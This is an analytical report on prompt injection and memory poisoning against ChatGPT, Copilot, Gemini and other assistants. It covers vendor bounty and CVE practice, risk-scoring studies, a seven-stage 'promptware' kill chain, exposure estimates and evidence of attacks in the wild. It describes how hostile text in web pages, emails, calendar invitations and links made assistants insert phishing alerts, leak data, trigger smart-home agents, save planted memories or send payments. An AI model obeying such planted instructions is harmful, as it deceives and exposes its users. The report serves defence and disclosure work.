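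| A malicious link leaks data after one click | Important, though SearchLeak was Critical | Data theft, up to $15,000 | Depends on whether the link takes over an agent, and how reliably |
| A web page plants a false medical note in memory | No exact match; closest to manipulated output | Context manipulation, up to $5,000 | Unclear whether the note counts as a harmful action |
| A web page puts a phishing link in one summary | Manipulated output, unless the link leads to a further harm | May not qualify as phishing, since the effect doesn't last | Unclear whether a misleading summary counts as a harmful action |

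SecurityWeek reports that Google's reward programme covers phishing made possible by "persistent, cross-user injection" of web code into a Google site that carries no warning about user-generated content. Google therefore requires persistence for this kind of reward, but it doesn't seem to pay extra for persistence when the attack steals data.

### Permiso's dispute over ChatGPhish

A misleading summary of this kind led to a dispute between OpenAI and the security company Permiso in 2026. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes an attack on a user who opened a web page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then followed instructions hidden in the page and added a fake security alert with a link. Nothing in the answer showed that the alert came from the page. A variant displayed a QR code, so that the victim would open the attacker's site on a phone, where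 the security tools on their computer can't check the address.

The user only has to ask for a summary to see the alert, but the phishing works only if they then follow the link or scan the code. ChatGPT also loaded the attacker's images without any further action from the user, but this revealed much less than EchoLeak or ShadowLeak did. The attacker learned the user's IP address and browser, and when ChatGPT answered. This could confirm that a particular target had read the page, but it didn't expose the conversation.

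Permiso reported the attack through Bugcrowd on 29 April. According to Permiso, OpenAI said the next day that the report didn't contain enough detail to reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller version with clearer steps and screenshots on 1 May. OpenAI first classified it as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published on 29 May. The Register reproduced the attack the same day, according to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026).

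OpenAI's first response seems reasonable, since Permiso did have more detail to give. The first report's title also mentioned "data exfiltration", which could suggest stolen conversations or files. The later labels are more puzzling. "Not Applicable" suggests OpenAI didn't think the problem qualified, while "duplicate" means someone else had reported it first. Permiso's timeline doesn't show whether OpenAI had accepted or rejected that earlier report. If it had accepted it, OpenAI knew about a problem that could still be exploited four weeks later. If it had rejected it, the duplicate label only repeated that decision.

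Permiso argues that people trust an alert more when it appears in ChatGPT's own answer than when it appears on a stranger's page. That is a good reason to show users which parts of an answer come from outside, but the attack is still less severe than direct data theft, because a careful user can decline to follow the link. Microsoft and Google seem to make a similar distinction, since both closed Zenity's reports about phishing links in their assistants.

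### Flaws that only the vendor can fix

Vendors also differ in what they tell the public after a fix. CVE numbers are most useful for software that customers install themselves, because customers can use them to check whether they have the patch. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini run on their vendors' servers, so a vendor can often fix a flaw without customers learning of it.

For years, the CVE programme's rules supported that silence. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve", a condition that flaws the vendor could fix alone didn't meet. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* reports that security researchers had long complained that the large cloud companies didn't publish such flaws.

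Microsoft changed its practice in June 2024. In the post *Toward greater transparency* (2024), it promised to issue a CVE for every critical flaw in its cloud services, even if customers didn't have to do anything (TechBriefly, *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed*, 2025). EchoLeak and SearchLeak therefore have CVE numbers, although customers had nothing to install. The promise covers only critical flaws, so Microsoft may not publish less serious ones.

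Even a published record may contain little that a customer can use. In its advisory, Microsoft describes SearchLeak in one sentence as a flaw that let an attacker disclose information over a network, and adds that it knew of no exploitation and had fully fixed the problem. It doesn't say how long the flaw had existed, or mention the link or Bing's role. Varonis published both of those details 11 days later and advised companies to look for suspicious Copilot search links. A company that had read only the advisory wouldn't have known to look for them. Microsoft may have been cautious because the same technique could work on other products, but it could have described the warning signs without explaining how to build the link.

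The public record is thinner for the other vendors' assistants:

| Flaw | What the vendor made public | Who published the details |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | CVE, severity score and advisory | Aim |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | CVE, severity label, score and advisory | Varonis |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | No CVE in the published accounts; OpenAI told Radware of the fix | Radware |
| ChatGPhish (OpenAI) | No CVE or advisory in the published accounts | Permiso |
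| Zenity's email attack on Gemini (Google) | A statement to the press about new defences | Zenity |
| Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | No CVE in the published accounts; Anthropic told Zenity the report was "informative" | Zenity |

Comparing assistants by their CVE counts is therefore misleading. Copilot will appear to have more flaws than ChatGPT partly because Microsoft publishes CVEs for Copilot's flaws. A low count may mean that a product is safe, or only that its vendor fixes flaws without publishing CVEs.

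Researchers fill part of the gap by publishing the flaws they find, and some vendors openly accept this. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who want a reward must give Google time to fix the problem before they publish, but Google doesn't try to control what they disclose. It also comments on drafts that researchers share. However, this covers only flaws that outsiders find and choose to write about. If a vendor's own staff discover that an assistant has been leaking data, the public will probably hear of it only if the vendor decides to publish.

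## How have independent researchers ranked the risk?

Researchers outside the large AI companies have tried two ways of ranking these attacks. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues scored 14 threats to users of Gemini and rated most of them High or above. In 2026, Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 attacks by how many of the seven stages of a malware campaign each one completed. Persistence is one of those stages, but it wasn't a factor in the Gemini scores. Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University worked on both studies, so they aren't independent of each other.

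### Fourteen threats to Gemini users

Nassi and colleagues attacked their own accounts on Gemini's website, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They put hostile text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, usually in the title or subject line. The text took effect after the user asked Gemini about their meetings, mail or files. The researchers sorted the threats into five classes:

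| Class | What the attacker does | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Misleads the user within one conversation | Offensive messages, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Plants an entry in Gemini's saved memory | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Turns the tool the user called to another purpose | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Uses one Gemini agent to set off another | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
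| Automatic app invocation | Makes Gemini open other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of them, stealing meeting titles, stealing email, a worm |

The last two classes got past a safeguard in Gemini's design. Only the central model can start an agent, and it receives only each agent's output. This should stop a hijacked calendar agent from opening the windows. But the calendar agent's output included the invitation's title, so the hostile text reached the central model. The text included an instruction to wait, and the user's next message, often just a thank-you, triggered the second agent.

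Of the 14 demonstrations Nassi and colleagues list, only memory poisoning was permanent. The other attacks ended with the conversation, although an invitation left in the calendar could start one again. Nassi and colleagues didn't test memory poisoning themselves. Their evidence that a stranger's text can poison Gemini's saved memory comes from an earlier blog post by Johann Rehberger.

Some of the other threats also go beyond what the experiments demonstrated. In the experiments, the email theft took the subject line of one message, and the calendar theft took the titles of six meetings. The paper presents the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

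### Scoring an open window

The researchers adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rate each threat's impact and likelihood separately, then look up the combination in a table.

Impact has four scales: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Each runs from Negligible to Critical, and the highest rating sets the overall impact. For the attack that opens a user's windows, the financial impact is Negligible and the operational impact is Minor, because the user can close them. The safety impact is Severe, because a burglar could climb in. The privacy impact is Critical, because someone could photograph the user at home, so the overall impact is Critical.

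Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs roughly a computing degree |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
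| User interaction | 2 | The victim makes a frequent kind of request |

*Likelihood* = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 up is Very likely, and a Very likely threat with Critical impact gets a Critical risk rating. (The paper's summary table gives 3 for Knowledge, although its definitions make an email address worth 2. The average would then be 2.67, with the same result.)

Whether the user's question counts as interaction doesn't change the likelihood rating here. If it didn't count, that factor would rise to 3, and the threat would still be rated Very likely. In CVSS, the same choice makes the difference between Critical and High for EchoLeak.

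Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated Very likely, so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. Phishing is rated Likely because the victim also has to hand over their details.

| Threats | Impact | Risk | Risk after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video, stealing email, worm | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Very High | Medium |
| Stealing meeting titles | Severe | Very High | Medium |
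| Offensive messages, boiler, lights, locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Spam, changing the calendar, downloading a file | Minor | Medium | Very Low |
| Disinformation in saved memory | Negligible | Low | Very Low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats are rated High or above. That percentage fits 11 of 15 threats, if the video attack counts twice, once by invitation and once by email. Counting it once gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

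The percentage depends on how the researchers divided the threats. Treating the boiler and the lights as one threat would lower it to 69%, and adding five more kinds of spam would bring it close to half. The percentage applies to their list and is weak evidence of what share of real attacks would be serious.

### What the likelihood score leaves out

The six factors mostly measure how hard an attack is to attempt, and none measures how often it works. An attack that needs only a laptop and an email address would therefore be rated "Very likely" even if Gemini ignored the hostile text nine times out of ten.

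Another problem with averaging is that five high scores can hide a very low one. Suppose an attack needs the vendor's confidential code, which scores 0 for Knowledge, but is as easy as possible in every other way. Its average is 2.5, so it would count as Very likely even though hardly anyone could carry it out. Multiplying the chances at each stage avoids this problem.

The score also leaves out the victim's calendar settings, which may hide invitations from unknown senders. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. They add that Google warns users that the stricter option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. They also argue that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. This last argument is persuasive for stalking and burglary, but less so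 for a campaign against thousands of strangers.

The researchers chose both the threats and the scores. They wrote that they wanted to "shatter the commonly held belief" that attacks on working AI products need deep expertise and expensive equipment. One of them, Or Yair, works for SafeBreach, which sells software for testing companies' defences. Still, the demonstrations support the view that these attacks require little skill or equipment. The privacy ratings are easier to question, since the experiment behind a Critical rating for stolen email leaked one subject line.

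### Why memory poisoning came last

Memory poisoning has the lowest rating of the 14, partly because of an apparent mistake. The paper's text rates disinformation's effect on safety as Minor, the same as spam's, but the summary table lists disinformation's overall impact as Negligible, which lowers the risk from Medium to Low.

A bigger reason is that the method, like a CVSS base score, doesn't account for how long an outcome lasts. The researchers also paired memory poisoning with a mild outcome. If the planted entry made Gemini leak the user's email in every conversation, the privacy harm alone would make its impact Critical. A false note about medication could also score Critical, which on the safety scale means a potentially life-threatening physical outcome.

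The Low rating therefore applies to one use of a poisoned memory, not to persistence in general.

### Google's changes and the lower ratings

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences and met the researchers on 6 March. It then sped up work it had already started.

Gemini now asks for confirmation before more kinds of risky action, including those involving Workspace data, other apps or connected devices. Google also improved its filtering of suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for hostile instructions. It says it reran the original attacks and many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but its statement doesn't give success rates or mention saved memory. It therefore isn't clear whether Gemini now asks before saving an entry prompted by outside text.

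Google thanked the researchers and said their work had helped it shut down a new kind of prompt injection. It also called the techniques "theoretical", even though the researchers had recorded the attacks on working products. Andy Wen, a Google Workspace security director, said that prompt injection is "going to be with us for a while" but that real cases are very rare, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

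The "after mitigation" ratings don't measure Google's changes. They estimate what would happen if an assistant adopted five defences that the researchers propose:

- **Context isolation** keeps one agent's working material away from the others.
- **Input and output checks** use fixed rules to catch offensive language or attempts to call an agent.
- **Control flow integrity** requires the user's confirmation when outside data leads to an action.
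- **Chaining prevention** limits how many agents or tools can run in one step without confirmation.
- **A/B testing** runs a request with and without the outside data, and asks the user to confirm if the results differ.

For saved memory, the researchers suggest blocking any new entry after a tool has brought in outside data. ChatGPT had a similar rule when Radware built ZombieAgent. A/B testing would be harder to use because many legitimate requests depend on outside data. If a user asks Gemini to add the meeting described in an email, the results will differ with and without that email, so Gemini will have to ask the user.

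The researchers then rescored likelihood, assuming that an attacker would now need a cluster of graphics processors, a doctorate in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months to prepare. The new average is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17, which is Unlikely. The Unlikely range ends at 1.2, so raising any one factor by a point would make the attack Moderately likely and return every threat with Critical impact to High risk.

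All five classes get the same six scores, even though only one of the defences applies to tool misuse. The assumption about skill is also doubtful, because Aim got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier without a computing cluster, by changing whom the email seemed to address. The estimate is a reasonable guess about how several strong defences would work together, but nobody has tested it.

### The promptware kill chain

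In 2011, the defence company Lockheed Martin described a computer break-in as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps that a defender can interrupt at any point. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to what they call promptware, prompts designed to behave like malware. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, had five stages. A February version added two more, reconnaissance and command-and-control.

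The table shows the stages the researchers identify in three attacks. The first is the Gemini attack that streamed video of the user through Zoom. The other two, SpAIware and ZombAI, are Rehberger's. In ZombAI, instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory directed it to check GitHub for new commands.

| Stage | What it means for an assistant | Gemini video attack | SpAIware | ZombAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
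| 1. Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it should refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The model reveals what data and tools it can reach | No | No | No |
| 4. Persistence | The text remains where the assistant will load it again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Command and control | The assistant fetches new orders from the attacker | No | No | Yes |
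| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, devices or people | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted, such as data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SpAIware shows how an attack can become more severe at each stage of the chain. With initial access alone, the hostile web page might have put a false sentence in one reply. Privilege escalation let the attacker use ChatGPT's memory tool. Persistence then extended the leak from one conversation to all of them.

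ZombAI added command and control, so the attacker could read the stolen data and then ask for something else. SpAIware's instruction was fixed when ChatGPT saved it, so the attacker had to decide in advance what to steal. Unlike ZombieAgent's email attack, neither attack spread to other people, so each new victim still had to come across the hostile text.

### What the review of 36 attacks found

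Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 published studies and incidents. They report that at least 21 covered four or more stages, and their table adds up to 22. None covered more than five.

| Period | Attacks | Four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 4.0 |

The researchers conclude that attacks have evolved from simple injections into campaigns with several stages. Most of the change came between 2023, which had only three cases, and 2024, and the average number of stages has barely changed since. The sample also includes only attacks that somebody thought worth publishing, so although it shows that researchers can combine four or five stages, it can't be used to estimate what share of all attempts get that far.

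The review is more useful for deciding where to defend. Most of the defences it covers try to keep hostile text out or stop the model from obeying it. The researchers found only three defences aimed at command and control, three at lateral movement and none at reconnaissance. Every defence that prevents a stage outright, instead of making it less likely, also makes the assistant noticeably less useful. The defences the review lists against poisoned memories are asking the user before the assistant saves anything and regularly resetting the system's stored state.

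### Does a longer chain mean a worse attack?

In an essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues call an attack that disappears after one interaction "a nuisance" and say a persistent one compromises the application "for good". Their description of persistent attacks is roughly right for ChatGPT's saved memory, where a planted note stays until someone removes it. But "a nuisance" is too dismissive, because EchoLeak ended after one reply and could still have exposed a company's secret plans.

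The number of stages is also a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. The Gemini video attack and ZombAI both reach five stages, but the first films a person at home and the second steals text from conversations. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that severity depends on which tools the assistant has, what those tools are allowed to do and whether a person must approve each action. A four-stage attack on an assistant that can only search the web may do less harm than a two-stage attack on one with access to a bank account.

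The number of stages also depends on how persistence is defined. The review gives the Gemini video attack a persistence stage because the invitation stays in the calendar. If the attack were classed as repeated instead, it would have four stages. The review even counts Reprompt, Varonis's attack on Microsoft Copilot, as persistent, though its persistence lasted only for the session.

Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the five-stage version, raises a similar objection. Kodem, which sells application security, asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way. The two versions of the paper suggest that they might not. The first lists a command-and-control channel as part of SpAIware, while the second attributes that channel to ZombAI and leaves SpAIware with four stages. Rehberger built both attacks on the same ChatGPT feature, so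 the revision may only make the names clearer, but it changed which attack ranked higher.

Kodem also thinks the comparison with malware is imprecise. There is no program to run, persistence often depends on chance, and an attack spreads only if people pass it on in their ordinary work. The measured success rates for memory poisoning support the point about chance. A longer attack chain may do more harm when it works, but it can also fail at more steps.

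The comparison can make the attacks sound more autonomous than they are. Brodt and colleagues write that reconnaissance lets an attack move through the stages by itself, but the Gemini attacks ran only after the user had asked about their calendar and then sent another message. That may change, since Nassi and colleagues expect attacks that need no request from the user, on software that runs a model whenever something arrives, such as Apple's notification summaries.

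Brodt and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. In their first version, they say that attackers may skip or merge stages, that the boundaries aren't always sharp, and that the framework is a tool for thinking and "not a rigid taxonomy". They also accept that an email left in a mailbox may never come up in a search. These answers are fair if a security team uses the chain to plan its defences, but weaker if someone uses the number of stages as a severity score.

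Kodem's advice on defence is closer to that of Brodt and colleagues than the title of its review suggests. Kodem argues that the boundary that matters is what the surrounding software lets the model do, and that many harmful failures need no jailbreak. It recommends assuming that hostile text will get in, then limiting tools, checking their inputs and asking for approval before irreversible actions. Brodt and colleagues also tell defenders to assume initial access and concentrate on the later stages. Kodem sells such controls, so it has a commercial incentive to recommend them, but Brodt and colleagues, who mostly work at universities, reached similar conclusions without that incentive.

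Kodem also fairly objects that the evidence is uneven, since some of the incidents come from the press or blog posts. It asks for labels that separate peer-reviewed work from anecdotes. One of the paper's examples of financial harm is AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent that sent about $105,000 to an attacker in 2025. According to the paper, the attacker had first gained access to the agent's control panel and queued the commands there. This is much closer to an ordinary break-in than to an attack through a stranger's email that an assistant reads.

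## How many users are exposed, and has anyone been attacked?

Only the vendors could count the exposed users, and they don't publish the figures. Outside researchers have found companies trying to plant advertising in assistants' memories and website owners hiding instructions for AI agents in their pages. Neither EchoLeak nor ZombieAgent has a publicly known victim. An OECD database includes a claim that ZombieAgent had victims, but Radware's own account of the attack doesn't support it.

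### From users to exposed users

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when Radware announced ZombieAgent in January 2026. That number is a poor measure of exposure because the email attack could only affect users who had linked a mailbox to ChatGPT.

A rough estimate shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a stranger's email could plant a lasting note in ChatGPT's memory. Radware did not demonstrate this, and OpenAI's rule about connectors and memory is meant to prevent it, but it is the combination that would worry defenders most. The number of exposed users is the number of weekly users multiplied by the share who meet each condition:

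| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ChatGPT in a given week | 800 million | 800 million | 800 million |
| Has a plan that includes the email connector | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Has linked a mailbox | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Has memory turned on | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Asks about their email that week | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Exposed users | 240,000 | 6.4 million | 73 million |

Only the 800 million figure comes from a source. The percentages are assumptions, and each applies to the people left after the row above.

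The middle estimate is 0.8% of ChatGPT's users. The high estimate is about 300 times the low one, although no single assumption varies by more than a factor of eight. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two rows about the connector. Memory adds less because Radware says it is on by default. If OpenAI published the number of accounts with a linked mailbox, outsiders could narrow the range from a factor of 300 to about six.

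An exposed user becomes a victim only if they receive the email and the attack works. If an attacker emailed a million ChatGPT users at random, about 8,000 would meet the middle conditions. Suppose ChatGPT retrieved the email for half of them, and the planted note was then stored and changed a later answer half the time, which is roughly in line with the laboratory results. The attacker would have 2,000 victims, or one for every 500 emails. An attacker who targeted a company where everyone had linked a work mailbox would need far fewer emails per victim.

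A malicious link that opens ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in works without the connector and on any plan. Under the middle assumption about memory, it would expose 640 million people, 100 times as many as the email. If everyone received both attacks and both always worked, the link would have more victims as long as more than 1% of people clicked it. Zero-click attacks are harder for victims to avoid, but they don't necessarily reach more people.

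### Advertising planted in memory

The best public evidence of attempted memory poisoning involves links of this kind. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant lasting promotional notes. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

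The companies put the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some also sent them by email. A click opened the reader's assistant and submitted a prompt that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In the most aggressive cases, the prompt told it to save a whole advertisement. The attack is persistent but requires one click. The companies built the buttons to plant these notes in the assistant's memory, though readers who clicked may well have wanted a summary.

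Microsoft counted attempts, but gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how often a saved note changed later advice. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that people had reported earlier. Its post includes a picture of a saved memory, but the captions in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* make clear that the website named in it is fictitious. The picture is evidence that the method worked on one assistant in January 2026, but not that any of the 31 companies succeeded.

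Microsoft could probably have learned more. Its post gives customers a search that finds employees who clicked such links, so it could have counted clicks among organisations that use its link-checking service. As the maker of Copilot, it could also have looked for saved memories with similar wording, though many customers would object to Microsoft reading them.

Fifty prompts is probably an undercount, because Microsoft searched email and most of the buttons are on websites. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made code and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The number of prompts is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one button on a popular site could reach more readers than the other 49 combined.

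Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, not a criminal group, and Microsoft compares the practice to adware. A note that favours one event-planning service probably does little harm. The prompts from health and finance sites are more worrying, but Microsoft's examples of the consequences, such as a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft also suggests that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust strangers' comments on it, which is plausible, but Microsoft's post includes no test of this.

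Even so, the study is important for judging the risk because it found ordinary companies, with no special skill, trying to write to the memories of strangers' assistants. A criminal could use the same kind of link to make an assistant recommend a fraudulent bank.

### Hostile text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes a search for instructions aimed at AI systems across 1.2 billion web addresses. The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and were collected in October 2025. The researchers confirmed injections, hidden or visible, on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

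Most of these injections weren't attacks on an assistant's user. Site operators had written about 81% of them, often to disrupt or detect software that copies their pages. The most common type was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 127 pages carried an injection left by a visitor, for instance in a comment. Tenable used a comment to get its instructions to ChatGPT.

The injections also rarely worked. The researchers tested some of them on 13 models, and compliance was highest among smaller models reading plain text, where it reached 8%. When the page kept its original structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for the crude text that people have put on websites, so they don't contradict the much higher rates for carefully designed attacks.

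In April 2026, Google described a similar search of Common Crawl, in which Gemini classified suspicious passages and people checked the results. Google found pranks, advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away and a few attempts to steal data. The theft attempts were cruder than the attacks researchers published in 2025, and Google concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. Injections it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be only a few pages.

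The security company Forcepoint found attempted fraud in the same month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, intended for an agent that can spend its user's money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected that the attackers were sharing tools.

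Later reports also suggest a financial motive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, that hid text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's tests, four of 26 models made the payment. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August. All of this is good evidence that people are attempting these attacks, but much weaker evidence that they have succeeded against users of ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini.

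Web searches also miss the attacks that matter most here, because they don't cover private email, shared documents or calendar invitations. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. Both searches started from phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. EchoLeak's email avoided such phrases, so the searches would probably have missed similar text on a website.

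### Why the lack of known victims is weak evidence

Microsoft told Aim that EchoLeak had affected no customers. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint published a threat model for memory poisoning in August 2026 but considers the success of such attacks in realistic deployments understudied. In November, David Kasabji of Conscia told O'Flaherty that memory poisoning was still mainly something researchers had demonstrated.

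How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that someone has used a particular flaw against real users. Let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about it if they had. If nobody reports an attack, the probability that one happened becomes:

*P*(attack | no report) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

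Suppose *p* is 50%. Hearing of no attacks lowers the probability to about 9% if the public learns of nine attacks in ten, but only to about 47% if it learns of one in ten.

For attacks on chat assistants, *d* is probably low, because victims are unlikely to notice a server-side leak or a false note in memory. If a thief later uses a stolen password, the victim has little reason to connect the theft with a question they asked ChatGPT about their email.

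The vendor has the records that could show whether anyone was attacked, and outsiders can't repeat its search. The vendor can look for the server address and wording that the researchers used, but a criminal who had found the same flaw would have used different ones. A vendor's statement that it found no exploitation is therefore better evidence than anyone else can offer, but its value depends on how the vendor searched. The vendor also has a commercial reason to hope it finds nothing.

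The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against large attacks than against small ones. Suppose each victim has a 1% chance of noticing the attack and reporting it publicly. The chance of at least one report is then about 10% with ten victims, and a report is almost certain with a thousand. An attacker who stole passwords from thousands of Copilot users would probably have been found out, while one who read a single executive's mail might not. This calculation assumes that victims notice independently, which is doubtful for false memories, because a planted note subtle enough to fool one person may well fool them all.

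The lack of reported attacks also has a less worrying explanation. Google points out that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that these attacks used to be difficult and unreliable. Criminals who can still get passwords with ordinary phishing emails may have had little reason to learn a new method. Google expects that to change as assistants become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

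### A theft reported by mistake

Reports of attacks can be unreliable too. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses AI to summarise news stories. According to its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025 "but incidents of data theft had already occurred".

Radware's account does not support this. It covers its researchers' demonstrations, when they reported the flaw and when OpenAI fixed it, and it mentions no victims. The OECD's title also overstates the attacks by using the term "account takeover", since none of Radware's four attacks involved logging in as the victim. The software most likely misclassified the demonstrations as crimes. Reporters often write that such an attack "steals" data, and a summary can easily leave out that the data was part of the researchers' test.

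The mistake also affects how the entry is classified. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could occur. The entry classifies ZombieAgent as an incident because "the harm is realized, not just potential". Anyone using the monitor to count real attacks on chat assistants would include one that Radware doesn't report.

The monitor also contains a smaller mistake about Microsoft's study. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that the study implicated more than 50 companies, but that is the number of prompts, which came from 31 companies. Both entries are labelled as AI-generated and carry a notice that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views, though a reader who finds the claim quoted elsewhere may not see the label or the notice.

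Someone could still have used ZombieAgent to steal data. Radware couldn't see other people's conversations, so it was in no better position than the OECD to know whether anyone had.

### Fixes and restrictions that reduce exposure

The vendor of an assistant can fix most flaws for everyone at once, which is an advantage over ordinary software. In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that used malicious links and memory poisoning to make Copilot leak data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. When people install a program themselves, as with OpenClaw, they remain exposed until they update it. If half of the remaining users updated each month, one in eight would still be exposed after three months.

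Users can't control how quickly a vendor fixes a flaw. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent 81 days after Radware first reported it, and everyone who met the attack's conditions remained exposed until then. These users could have protected themselves by unlinking their mailboxes, but Radware didn't publish the flaw until January, after the fix. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the flaw had existed before Radware found it.

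Standing restrictions reduce exposure to attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The main ones that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have described, or that researchers have run into, each leave something open:

| Vendor | Restriction | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After using a connector, ChatGPT can't use memory in the same chat | Planting a memory by email | Files that the user shares |
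| OpenAI | ChatGPT limits which web addresses it opens | Sending stolen data to an attacker | False notes, which don't need to send anything out |
| Google | Gemini asks for confirmation before more kinds of risky action | Deleting events or operating devices | Misleading answers |
| Microsoft | Copilot filters known injection patterns and separates outside content from the user's instructions | Attacks through emails and documents | New wording, and prompts inside links |
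| Microsoft | Users can inspect and delete Copilot's memories, or turn the feature off | Long-lasting effects | Users who never check |

Separating outside content, as Microsoft does, would do little against the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the prompt in the link arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft's filter might still catch the request to remember a company, but people often have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember something.

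Radware encountered OpenAI's restrictions in late 2025, and OpenAI then added a further limit on links. It may have changed these restrictions since. Google's are also still changing. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

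Default settings may matter as much as these restrictions, because most people probably never change them. More users are exposed when memory is on by default, and fewer when they have to link a mailbox themselves. Nassi and colleagues expect few Gemini users to choose the stricter calendar setting.

New features can also remove one of the conditions in the estimate, which is that the user asks about email. Gavish notes that an indirect prompt injection may not need any input from the user. ChatGPT's email-triggered tasks, for example, run without the user asking. The middle estimate halves the number of exposed users to account for this condition, but that reduction doesn't apply to people who have such a task.
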